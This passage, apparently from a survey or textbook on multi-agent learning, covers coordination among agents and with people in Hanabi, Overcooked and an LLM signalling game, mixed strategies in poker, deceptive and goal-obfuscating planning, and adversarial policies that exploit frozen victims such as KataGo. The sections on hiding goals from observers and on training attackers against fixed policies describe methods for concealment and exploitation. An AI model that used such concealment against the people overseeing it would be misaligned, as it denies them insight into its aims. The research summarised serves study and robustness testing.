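Cross-play among agents trained by one method imperfectly predicts how well they play with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The self-play agent did well in cross-play, scoring 20.99 with agents trained from other seeds, but averaged 9.15 with people. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people and got the higher score on 15 of the 20 decks, with two ties. These scores include points earned before a third mistake, which ended 85% of the games with the self-play agent and 45% of those with the Other-Play agent.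 For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on an online Hanabi site average 17.

### Overcooked: who gives way in the corridor

An unexpected move hurts an agent much more in cooperation than in competition. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but it gets 7 if a human opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent counts on its partner to make the best move and expects 8 points, but both get 1 if the partner does something else. This is one reason success against human champions at Go is little evidence of how well self-play prepares an agent to work with people.

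To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, dish it up and deliver it, and each delivery earns both of them the same reward. They trained some agents in self-play, some in a population of agents that learned together, and some with a model of human play. They made this model by *behaviour cloning*, training a network to predict what a person would do in each situation, using about 16 recorded games between people for each of five kitchens.

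Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model earned significantly more than either other kind. They did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suggest that weaknesses in the human model or in the training held them back in those two.

One of the kitchens has a loop that the cooks must walk around. On a given part of the task, the self-play agents usually acted as if everybody would go the same way around, either clockwise or counterclockwise. People had no such preference, so an agent would keep colliding with its human partner until the person gave way. When carrying onions, the agents trained with the human model usually adapted to the person's route.

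The advantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones, probably because people learned the agents' habits during the game. A team can therefore score well even when the person does all the adapting.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that the human model helped only because it exposed the agent to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely but suggested testing it by training one agent on many kitchens. Later work, described below, found that varied kitchens do help a good deal, so the explanation is more plausible than they thought.

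### Equal scores, unequal trust

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, asked whether people liked the partners they scored well with. Each of 29 adults played three games with the Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program that uses common human conventions, without knowing which was which. Scores did not differ significantly between the two partners (p = 0.709), although a study of 29 people could have missed a modest difference.

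The participants nevertheless clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about teamwork, trust and understanding. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that they found the learned partner unpredictable and unreliable, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well. Most participants rated themselves as fairly experienced players, so they may have been especially annoyed by a partner that ignored the conventions they knew. Beginners might have minded less.

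*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports a larger experiment with a similar result. It tested hand-written and learned Hanabi agents, first playing with each other and then with 241 people. A team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than other measures, including how varied the agent's actions were and how well it played with other AI agents. Optimising only the score may therefore produce a capable partner that people would rather not work with.

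### Other-Play and its relatives

Hu and colleagues' remedy, *Other-Play*, stops the two copies from relying on labels that a stranger might use differently. A *symmetry* of a game is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both give a reward of 1.0. In every training game, Other-Play draws a random symmetry for each player and uses it to relabel that player's view of the game. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 5! = 120 ways to rearrange the colours, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains. One copy's red may be the other's blue, so a rule such as "red means play your newest card" stops earning rewards.

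If J(π¹, π²) is the average score of two players with policies π¹ and π², self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), while Other-Play maximises

E_φ[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where φ is a randomly drawn symmetry and φ(π²) is the partner's policy with its labels changed accordingly. In the lever game, an agent that always pulls lever 4 now faces a partner that is equally likely to pull any of the nine, and earns 0.11. No relabelling can move the odd lever, so an agent that always pulls it earns 0.9. In the experiments, separately trained Other-Play agents all chose the odd lever.

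The method assumes that the designer can list the symmetries, but *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that computing them is hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns them instead. In Hanabi, applying its 11 learned symmetries to trained policies lowered the score from 23.59 to 23.34, so they were nearly exact.

Other-Play also doesn't remove conventions that don't depend on the relabelled features. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention still works however the colours are rearranged, but a new partner is no more likely to guess it than one that depends on colour. The proof that Other-Play is the best choice assumes that the partner's designer chose it too, so the proof doesn't cover human partners, who have no designer.

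In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) reward the agent for keeping its choices random during training, then make it always take its most likely action afterwards. This method does not need a list of symmetries. They illustrate the idea with a game in which two players each choose A, B or C. The players get 2 if both choose A or both choose B, lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B, and get 1 if either chooses C. Agents trained by self-play settle on A or B, so agents from separate runs average 0 when paired, less than the 1 they would get by choosing C.

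With a strong enough reward for randomness, neither A nor B can become more likely than the other. If the partner chooses each of them with probability a, choosing A earns 2a − 2a + (1 − 2a) = 1 − 2a on average, while C always earns 1. C becomes the most likely action in every run, so every trained agent chooses it.

Forkel and colleagues report that increasing the reward for randomness in a standard training algorithm gave close to perfect cross-play in Hanabi between agents trained from different seeds, better than all the specialised methods before it. Part of the failure that earlier studies blamed on self-play may therefore have come from too little randomness in training. However, the approach failed in another card game, Yokai, where a reward strong enough to make agents from all the seeds agree left them playing extremely badly. The Hanabi agents were also paired only with agents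 trained by the same algorithm, not with humans.

### Ignoring what the partner might have meant

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) changes how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. The agent works out what it knows as if the partner had acted at random, then chooses the best action based on that. It therefore learns from a red hint only which cards are red, and infers nothing about why the partner gave it. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* describes the first level of the method as close to purely *grounded* play, which relies only on information from the game itself. Higher levels repeat the procedure with the previous level in place of the random partner, which lets the agent infer some meaning from a hint beyond the cards it identifies.

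*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on Cat & Dog, a small game that shows the effect clearly. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. If he declines to guess, they gain 0.5. Alice can turn a light on or off without affecting the score, give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the animal from Bob, or end the game for a gain of 1 point.

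The players earn 10 if both think that "on" means "cat", but lose 10 if one of them thinks it means "dog". If both conventions are equally common among strangers, signalling earns 0 on average. In off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random, so he still thinks that each animal is equally likely. He therefore expects a guess to earn 0 and prefers the 0.5. Alice does best to remove the wall and earn 10 − 5 = 5, which is also the most that two strangers can reliably earn.

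This caution is a disadvantage when players could establish a convention during the game. If a person has used the same signal correctly five times, their partner has good reason to trust it, but Hayler and colleagues note that off-belief learning discards that evidence, along with anything else the person's choices might mean. The method also requires a model of the game that is good enough to compute what a random partner's actions would imply.

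### Practising with many partners

Another approach keeps the conventions and exposes the learner to many of them. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, in which researchers first train several self-play agents from different seeds. They save frozen copies from early, middle and late in training to represent partners of different skill levels. A new agent then learns a best response to this mixed population. In a cooking game, such agents scored significantly higher with new human partners than self-play agents did, and also higher than agents trained with a cloned human model.

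The training population has to include partners similar to the one the agent will eventually work with. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wanted to make tomato soup, although onion soup was the better choice under the game's rewards. All of the agent's training partners had learned to pursue rewards, so none had behaved like this. The agent ignored the person's plan and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

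Adding training partners does not necessarily add variety. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained learners with human-inspired programs and found that most played well only with partners they had met in training. Hu and colleagues also tried population training in Hanabi but did not get high cross-play scores.

Some methods therefore deliberately train partners with different conventions. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) explains that CoMeDi does this by training partners to score badly with each other, with a safeguard against agents that sabotage the game whenever they detect an unfamiliar partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that, with 25 people in the looped Overcooked kitchen, CoMeDi was the only method to beat the average score of 3.25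 that people got with an expert human partner, though the margin was barely significant (p = 0.045).

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary the kitchens as well as the partners. They note that earlier work got good results with people by using self-play alone across many kitchens. A habit such as always going clockwise is less useful when the next kitchen has no loop. But training across many kitchens does not remove conventions entirely. When Zhang and colleagues put agents trained this way in the same position, holding an onion beside a pot, some preferred to walk left and others to go up to the pot.

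They trained six of these agents across generated kitchens and added their early, middle and late versions to form a population. They then trained a new agent with this population, also across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some anticipation of the partner's actions. In the human test, 73 people played a short game with an agent from each of six methods. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. Its score is more impressive because it had never seen the test kitchens, while most of the rival agents had trained in them.

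The variety of kitchens and the prediction task probably contributed more to the result than the variety of partners. On the researchers' measure of how differently partners acted in the same situation, their population scored 0.299, compared with 0.429 for CoMeDi's, and removing the prediction task lowered cross-play scores. The agent learned to recognise roughly how skilled its partner was and adapt, for instance by making sure at least one soup got finished when the partner was weak. It did not learn the detailed intentions of particular partners, and the human test covered only two kitchens.

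Progress is slow partly because tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) offers Hanabi agents trained on human games as stand-ins for human partners, along with 3,079 of the games for others to learn from. These stand-ins make it easier to compare methods, but the Overcooked study found that real people may adapt to a partner in ways that a cloned model does not.

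### Signals and what they mean

Agents that can send messages develop private meanings the same way they settle on a lever. At first a signal means nothing. If the sender happens to use it slightly more often in one situation, the receiver earns more by responding to that situation. This rewards the sender for using the signal there. The resulting code may work perfectly between the two agents and be unreadable to anyone else.

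Researchers can find out what a signal means by looking at what the receiver does next. Hu and colleagues recorded 1,000 self-play games for each of several Hanabi agents and calculated how often each hint led to each play or discard. If "blue" usually leads one agent to play its second card and another to discard its first, they will misunderstand each other. These averages can miss a meaning that depends on the rest of the situation, so a hint that seems to have no consistent effect may still carry information.

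Language models can adopt conflicting conventions even though they start with words that already have meanings, which should give them an advantage. In the game Cat & Dog, Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently took "light on" to mean "cat", while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Each called its choice natural in its written reasoning, though Gemini had first acknowledged that the choice was arbitrary. An overseer who read both explanations would spot the clash, but the two players saw only the light and not each other's reasoning.

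Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same position to see how stable the signals' meanings were. Several models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the signal carried no information. They then renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light", and separately translated the game into German. Neither change affects the payoffs, but both changed the behaviour of some models. When asked to write a complete strategy as a program, models often paired the options in alphabetical order. This pairing differs between English and German, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

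Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made it do worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and in the other cases it turned the light on regardless of the animal. More capable models are not reliably better at this. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe strategy that larger ones missed, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 did. More reasoning did, however, lead Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the safe option more often.

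Shared meanings can also help the models. In a game where players matched hints to cards by what the words suggest, models that chose their moves one at a time did as well as people and used the same strategies.

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a short set of written instructions that all developers would give to their models. The instructions are to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed. With these instructions, models playing Cat & Dog consistently removed the wall. The instructions reduced the failure rate in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where the players needed to develop a convention during play, the models kept choosing the safe option and never developed one.

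## Randomisation and concealment against opponents

Being predictable helps an agent coordinate with partners but lets opponents exploit it, so correct play against an opponent may require choosing some actions at random. An agent can also act so that an opponent watching it infers the wrong goal or cannot tell which goal it has.

### A game that punishes predictability

Suppose an attacker chooses site A or site B to attack, and a defender simultaneously chooses one to guard. The attacker gains 2 from an unguarded A, 1 from an unguarded B, and nothing from a guarded site. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

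Let p be the probability that the attacker picks A. If the defender guards A, the attacker earns only from attacks on B and averages 1 − p. If the defender guards B, the attacker averages 2p. A defender who knows p will guard whichever target leaves the attacker with less. Raising p lowers the first amount and raises the second, so the smaller of the two is highest when they are equal. Setting 1 − p = 2p gives p = 1/3 and an average of 2/3 for the attacker.

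| Probability of picking A | Attacker's average if A is guarded | Attacker's average if B is guarded | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always B) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 (a fair coin) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 (always A) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The attacker should go to B, the less valuable site, twice as often as A because the defender has more reason to guard A. If the defender guards A with probability q, the attacker earns an average of 2(1 − q) by attacking A and q by attacking B. These are equal at q = 2/3, and the attacker then earns an average of 2/3 whichever site it picks. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

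A policy's *exploitability* is how much it loses, relative to equilibrium play, against an opponent that plays a best response to it. Here, exploitability is 2/3 for always picking A, 1/6 for the fair coin and 0 for the equilibrium policy.

An observer who knows the attacker's equilibrium policy completely still cannot be certain of the attacker's next move. Their best guess is B, which will be right two times in three. Watching more games cannot improve this, because there is nothing left to learn about the policy. The observer can, however, predict totals well. Out of 300 attacks, about 100 will be on A, give or take eight or so.

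The guess doesn't help the defender either. Guarding B every time stops two thirds of the attacks, but the remaining third earn the attacker 2 each, which again averages 2/3 per attack. Guarding A every time stops only a third, and the rest earn 1 each, for the same average.

A computer's "random" choices usually come from a generator that follows fixed rules, so anyone who knew the generator's internal state could predict every move. An opponent normally has no access to that state, but an overseer might.

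### Bluffing in the right proportion

In poker, any habit that links a player's bets to their hidden cards gives opponents information about those cards. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips on the last round, and a player bets 100 more, either with an unbeatable hand or as a bluff with a losing hand. The opponent can fold or call, and calling wins 200 chips against a bluff and loses 100 otherwise. If a fraction b of such bets are bluffs, calling earns 200b − 100(1 − b) = 300b − 100 chips on average. This is zero at b = 1/3, so knowing the fraction does not tell the opponent whether to call. If the player never bluffed, the opponent would always fold, and if half the bets were bluffs, calling would earn 50 chips on average.

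Real poker has far too many situations to work out this way by hand. Heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2017), which describes their program Libratus. Libratus learned from a simplified version of the game that treated similar bets and similar hands as identical. Then, during play, it computed a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached.

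The learning algorithm, *counterfactual regret minimisation*, is a form of self-play. After each simulated hand, it calculates how much more or less each available action would have earned than the one taken, and adds the difference to a running total called that action's *regret*. Actions with higher regret become more likely. In the attacker's game, if the attacker picks A and finds it guarded, the regret for B rises by 1. Once the attacker favours B, the defender learns to guard B, and the regret for A rises. The current strategies may keep cycling, but in two-player zero-sum games their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

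Libratus beat four specialist professionals over 120,000 hands of poker in January 2017, winning an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (a *big blind* is a forced bet that serves as the unit of winnings). During each hand, it raised or lowered all its later bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8%, so that opponents had to keep adapting to new sizes.

Making such a program more predictable can improve its results against a fixed opponent, but a person could learn to exploit it. In an earlier test, Brown and Sandholm took the basic strategy, before any detailed computation during play, and removed some of its rarely chosen actions on the last two betting rounds. Against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, the result went from a loss of 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a win of 18. The margins of error were 15 and 21, so the improvement is uncertain. Brown and Sandholm point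 out that the change also made the strategy more predictable and so more exploitable by an opponent that adjusts. They did not use the change on those rounds in the full program.

### Six players and a fixed policy

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) extended the approach to six players with a program called Pluribus. Before acting, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, balances those choices against each other, and then plays the one for its actual cards. Betting only with the best hand would be profitable until opponents noticed and learned to fold.

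Searching ahead, which works well in chess and Go, can undo this balance. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the first player moves secretly and the second then replies. If the first player assumes that the second will choose each option a third of the time, all three moves look equally good. A program could then break the tie by playing rock every time, and it would always lose to an opponent who switched to paper. Such ties did no harm to the robot crossing an empty grid, because nobody was trying to exploit its choice. Pluribus handles this problem by allowing for opponents who switch between four styles of play later in the hand, at least one of which is likely to beat an unbalanced strategy.

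In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each day against five professionals from a pool of 13. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths (p = 0.028). The professionals kept the same aliases throughout so that players could track one another's habits. Pluribus won with a fixed policy that did not adjust to its opponents' habits, even though they were looking for patterns in its play.

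There is less evidence about what the professionals found hard to read, and it is mostly comments rather than measurements. Darren Elias, who lost to five copies of Pluribus over 5,000 hands, praised its mixed strategies in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the result. He said that people try to do the same, but most cannot be random consistently enough. Some of the programs' bets were also unfamiliar. Sandholm and Brown (2017) said in an online question session that Libratus could bet anything from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot, and used extreme sizes in situations where people never had. Pluribus often made "donk bets", opening a round with a bet after ending the previous one with a call, which players conventionally consider a mistake. Like Move 37, these bets were surprising because they departed from human habit. The surprise would wear off once opponents had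 seen enough hands, but the uncertainty from a mixed strategy would remain.

Two-player zero-sum games whose rules favour neither side are the only games in which equilibrium play guarantees that a player will not lose on average. Brown and Sandholm show how the guarantee can fail with more players, using a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player computes a different one, their points will probably not be evenly spaced, for the same reason that separately trained agents pull different levers. Pluribus therefore has no theoretical guarantee and is supported only by its results.

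Even with two players or two teams, a program is protected only as far as it approximates equilibrium. People learned to beat programs that had defeated top players of the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2. Brown and Sandholm suggest this was because the programs' training methods did not guarantee convergence to equilibrium. Training an *adversarial policy* to make one particular victim fail automates the search for such weaknesses.

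Heads-up limit hold'em, a simpler game with fixed bet sizes, had a near-optimal solution before Libratus played. After the six-player result, Noam Brown said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that this was the final milestone and that the researchers would "close the books on poker". The title of Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It* indicates that human play has changed too. In no-limit games, "optimal" can only mean a good approximation. Players can also win more by departing from that strategy to exploit an opponent's mistakes, but they then risk becoming exploitable themselves.

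### Paths that hide their destination

A robot or vehicle may need to hide its goal, whereas a poker player hides cards but has a known goal. Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina formalised *deceptive path planning* in 2017 as reaching a goal while delaying an observer's recognition of it. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes their observer as naive, assigning each goal a probability based on path cost, much as in Dragan and Srinivasa's formula. A step is deceptive if the observer then considers the real goal no more likely than some other goal. Every path has a *last deceptive point*, after which the real goal remains the most likely, though this may be the starting point.

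Suppose a robot moves one square at a time, and two equally likely goals lie ten rows above its starting square, one three columns to the left and the other three columns to the right. Its actual goal is the one on the right.

- If it goes right first and then up, it takes 13 steps and gives its goal away on the first.
- If it goes up first and then right, it also takes 13 steps, but the observer stays at even odds until the last three.
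- If it visits the left-hand goal first and then crosses over, it takes 19 steps. The observer favours the wrong goal for most of the trip, until the robot is again three steps from the right one.

The second route conceals the goal without lengthening the path, because the robot can choose among equally short paths. The third takes six extra steps and doesn't delay the last deceptive point. Masters and Sardina measure how deceptive a path is by the number of truthful steps in it and the distance left after the last deceptive point. By both measures, the second and third routes are equally deceptive. The detour is worthwhile only if it matters that the observer holds a false belief, for instance because they send their only guard to the left-hand goal.

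Chakraborti and colleagues draw the same distinction between hiding the truth and showing something false. Legible motion would take the first route.

The weakness of deceptive path planning is its assumption that the observer is naive. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) describes Masters and Sardina's method as heading first for a decoy, the one closest to the true goal if there are several. If a robot did this on every trip, an observer who knew the rule could use the decoy as a clue to the real destination. The robot would have to vary its routes, which again means using a mixed strategy. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) studies an observer that learns over repeated trips.

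Researchers have tested deceptive paths on both human and programmed observers, but in simple conditions. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) notes that optimisation-based methods mostly plan for a single agent in a static environment. Learned planners have trouble generalising to new environments, new placements of goals and decoys, and new forms of deception.

### Plans that fit several goals

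*Goal obfuscation* takes advantage of what the observer cannot see. Suppose the observer's sensor reports only whether a robot moved vertically or horizontally. A trip north then looks the same as a trip south. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) calls a plan *k-ambiguous* if at least k goals are still possible given everything the observer's sensor reports. Unlike a deceptive path, such a plan can keep the goal hidden even after the robot arrives.

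An opponent who has a copy of the planning software may still find the goal. Suppose the planner hides goal 1 by producing sensor readings that also fit goal 2, and hides goal 2 by producing readings that also fit goal 3. An opponent who sees readings that fit goals 1 and 2 can run the software once for each, and if only goal 1 reproduces those readings, goal 1 must be the real one. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish *private* plans, which leave several goals possible, from *secure* ones, for which the planner would produce the same readings whichever of those goals was real. A secure plan, like an equilibrium strategy, doesn't depend on the opponent's ignorance of the method.

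### Rewarding or penalising information

The methods so far plan against an explicit observer model. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, instead change the training objective of an agent they call Alice. She knows which of several goals is worth a reward, while a second agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. Her objective is

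J = E[r] + β I(A; G | S)

where E[r] is her expected reward. The term I(A; G | S) is the *mutual information* between her action A and the goal G, given the state S she is in. It measures how much her actions reveal about the goal. A positive β rewards her for revealing it, and a negative β rewards her for hiding it.

To calculate the information term, the researchers compare Alice's action probabilities for the current goal with her average probabilities over all goals, which they describe as her habit when she doesn't know the goal. If two goals are equally likely and she always steps left for one and right for the other, a step reveals 1 bit, which is enough to identify the goal. If she always steps up, a step reveals nothing. If she steps up half the time for either goal and otherwise steps towards the current one, a step reveals half a bit on average.

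In the first test, the goals were the top corners of a five-by-five grid. With β at 0.025, Alice signalled her goal with her first step. With β at −0.025, she went up as far as she could before turning, which did not lengthen her trip. With β at 0, which is ordinary training, she learned a random mixture of the two styles, so how legible she was depended on the seed.

The researchers then froze Alice's policy and trained Bob to reach the same goal. He took about 30% longer with an Alice who hid her goal than with one who shared it, and she beat him to the goal more often by a similar margin. The results come from five Alices of each kind, each paired with the best of ten Bobs. This is a fairly demanding test of concealment because it uses the best Bob and lets him learn from Alice's finished policy, which Masters and Sardina's naive observer cannot do.

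Alice could hide her goal in that grid without losing reward, so a second game made hiding it require a longer route. Alice had to pick up a key before going through one of two doors. A nearby key fitted only the correct door, but picking it up revealed her goal to Bob, who had a shorter way to the doors. A master key further away fitted both. With β at 0 or 0.25, Alice never took the master key, and Bob beat or tied with her almost every time. With β at −0.25, she learned to take it in about half of the cases, and Bob beat or tied with her in well under half of the games. Alice learned this while training alone, where the longer route reduced her reward, and it helped her when she later competed against Bob.

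Training without an observer is useful if practice with real opponents would be dangerous or expensive. However, the information in the actions only sets an upper limit on what an observer can infer about the goal. If that information is zero, nobody can guess the goal from an action in a known state better than by chance. A high value does not ensure that a partner will understand, because the partner may be unable to decode the signal, so the guarantee is stronger for hiding a goal than for sharing it. Both games were tiny, and Bob was always a neural network trained on Alice's behaviour, so the results are weak evidence about people who see her for the first time.

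### When friend and foe are both watching

Many agents act in view of partners and opponents at the same time. A footballer who feints to mislead a defender may also mislead a teammate. If a partner and an opponent see the same thing, start with the same beliefs and reason in the same way, they will reach the same conclusion about the agent's goal, so no movement can inform one without informing the other.

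*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) assumes that the partner and the opponent have different sensors and that the agent knows both. In its example, a truck delivers two of four packages. Two of the four are stored at factory A and two at factory B, so there are six possible pairs. The partner has a database that shows which factory each loaded package came from, and the opponent does not. If the truck loads both packages at A, the partner knows which pair it is, while the opponent still has six possibilities. If the truck loads one at each factory, the partner has four possibilities.

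They score a plan by the difference in the number of goals that each side still considers possible:

GD = (goals possible for the opponent − goals possible for the partner) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of candidate goals. Loading both packages at A scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the maximum, and loading one at each scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. A designer can also set limits in advance. If a plan leaves the opponent with at least k equally likely goals and the partner with at most j, then a perfectly rational opponent can name the true goal with probability at most 1/k, and a perfectly rational partner with probability at least 1/j.

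The researchers tested this on six standard planning problems, including stacking blocks and delivering goods, with 30 versions of each. Their exact method worked only on the three simpler problems. On the other three, a faster search achieved average scores of 0.24 to 0.36, consistently better than those of methods that considered only a partner or only an opponent. Both limits were set at three goals, which guarantees only that the partner is no worse informed than the opponent. All the observers were mathematical models. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) presents the same framework and still describes the combined problem as a significant technical challenge.

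Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that an agent could use signals that mean more to its allies because of prior communication, which would give partners an advantage even without better cameras. Such a signal is a private convention like those of the Hanabi agents, but it is meant to confuse outsiders. The advantage may not last, because a patient opponent could learn the code by watching how the partner responds, as Hu and colleagues did with Hanabi hints. Changing the code regularly would help, but a new partner would then have more to learn. The six planning problems did not test this, because each observer's sensor stayed fixed.

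Another possible answer is to train the agent in two modes, legible with partners and secretive with opponents, and switch between them. Strouse and colleagues' objective makes this easy in principle, since only the sign of β has to change. But they trained a separate Alice for each setting and assumed she knew in advance whether Bob was a friend or a foe. They did not test an agent that had to find out which he was, or one watched by a friend and a foe at the same time. Switching modes cannot make the agent legible to the friend and secretive to the foe in that last case, because both see the same actions.

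## How opponents find hidden weaknesses in strong policies

Strouse and colleagues froze Alice's policy and trained Bob against it to find out how much her moves revealed. An attacker can use the same method to try to beat a strong policy. The attacker doesn't need to understand how the policy works, because a second network can play against it millions of times and learn which situations make the policy fail. The designers may not know about those situations if they have mostly watched the policy play against people and copies of itself.

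### Training against a frozen policy

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out the basic procedure for training an adversarial policy. They call the agent under attack the *victim* and assume that its policy π_v no longer changes, which is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. The victim's moves then become part of how the environment responds to the attacker. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game goes from state s to state s′ when the attacker plays a and the victim plays b. The attacker faces

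T_α(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_v(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

Finding a weakness in a strong policy is an ordinary single-agent learning problem when the victim has stopped learning. The attacker gets a reward for winning and only needs to see the victim's actions, not its network's internals.

The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might exist. For example, the attacker who tosses a fair coin in the two-site game has a true exploitability of 1/6, or about 0.17. Suppose training only finds a defender who guards A 90% of the time. The attacker then earns 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 instead of the equilibrium 2/3, so the measured exploitability is about 0.12.

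A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows this for another kind of learned attacker, one that is not an opponent in a game. It tested six defended agents against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence were mostly different from the strongest 5% against another. Someone who reused the settings that had broken an earlier agent could easily mistake a vulnerable new agent for a robust one.

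### A robot that wins by lying down

Gleave and colleagues took simulated robots that other researchers had trained in self-play for at least 680 million time steps and trained adversaries against them for only 20 million each, less than 3% as long. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of games. An adversary in the blocker's role won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

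The runner lost to the adversary because of what it observed. When the researchers fixed its reading of the opponent's position at a typical starting value, the blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, but the normal blocker's win rate against it rose to 78%. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain the adversary's success; it had found particular postures that disrupted this policy.

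The attack worked better against some victims and robot types than others. In sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won less often than normal opponents did. Four-legged robots, which gave the adversary fewer joints to pose, were much harder to beat.

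Training the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new adversary tripped the runner by lying in its path, which Gleave and colleagues took as a sign that the retraining had at least removed the runner's confusion.

All these robots were clumsy by human standards, so a much stronger policy might still have had no such weaknesses.

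### Beating KataGo with a ring of stones

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested that possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Like AlphaGo, KataGo combines search with a network that proposes moves and evaluates positions. The amount of search per move is measured in *visits*. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players.

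The attacker had *gray-box access*, meaning it could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but could not use the network's weights. It played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than to imitate it.

The access also improved the adversary's search. An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent would play the way it does, whereas the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. These predictions were approximate because they left out KataGo's own search. Simulating that search too would make them exact, but would multiply the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The adversary started from random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so it trained first against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones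 as its win rate rose.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against it when KataGo's search was turned off. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for a large area that still contained a few enemy stones. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of these games. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it predicted the results of these games far more accurately than KataGo did, estimating its own chance of winning at 98.6% and winning 98.8%.

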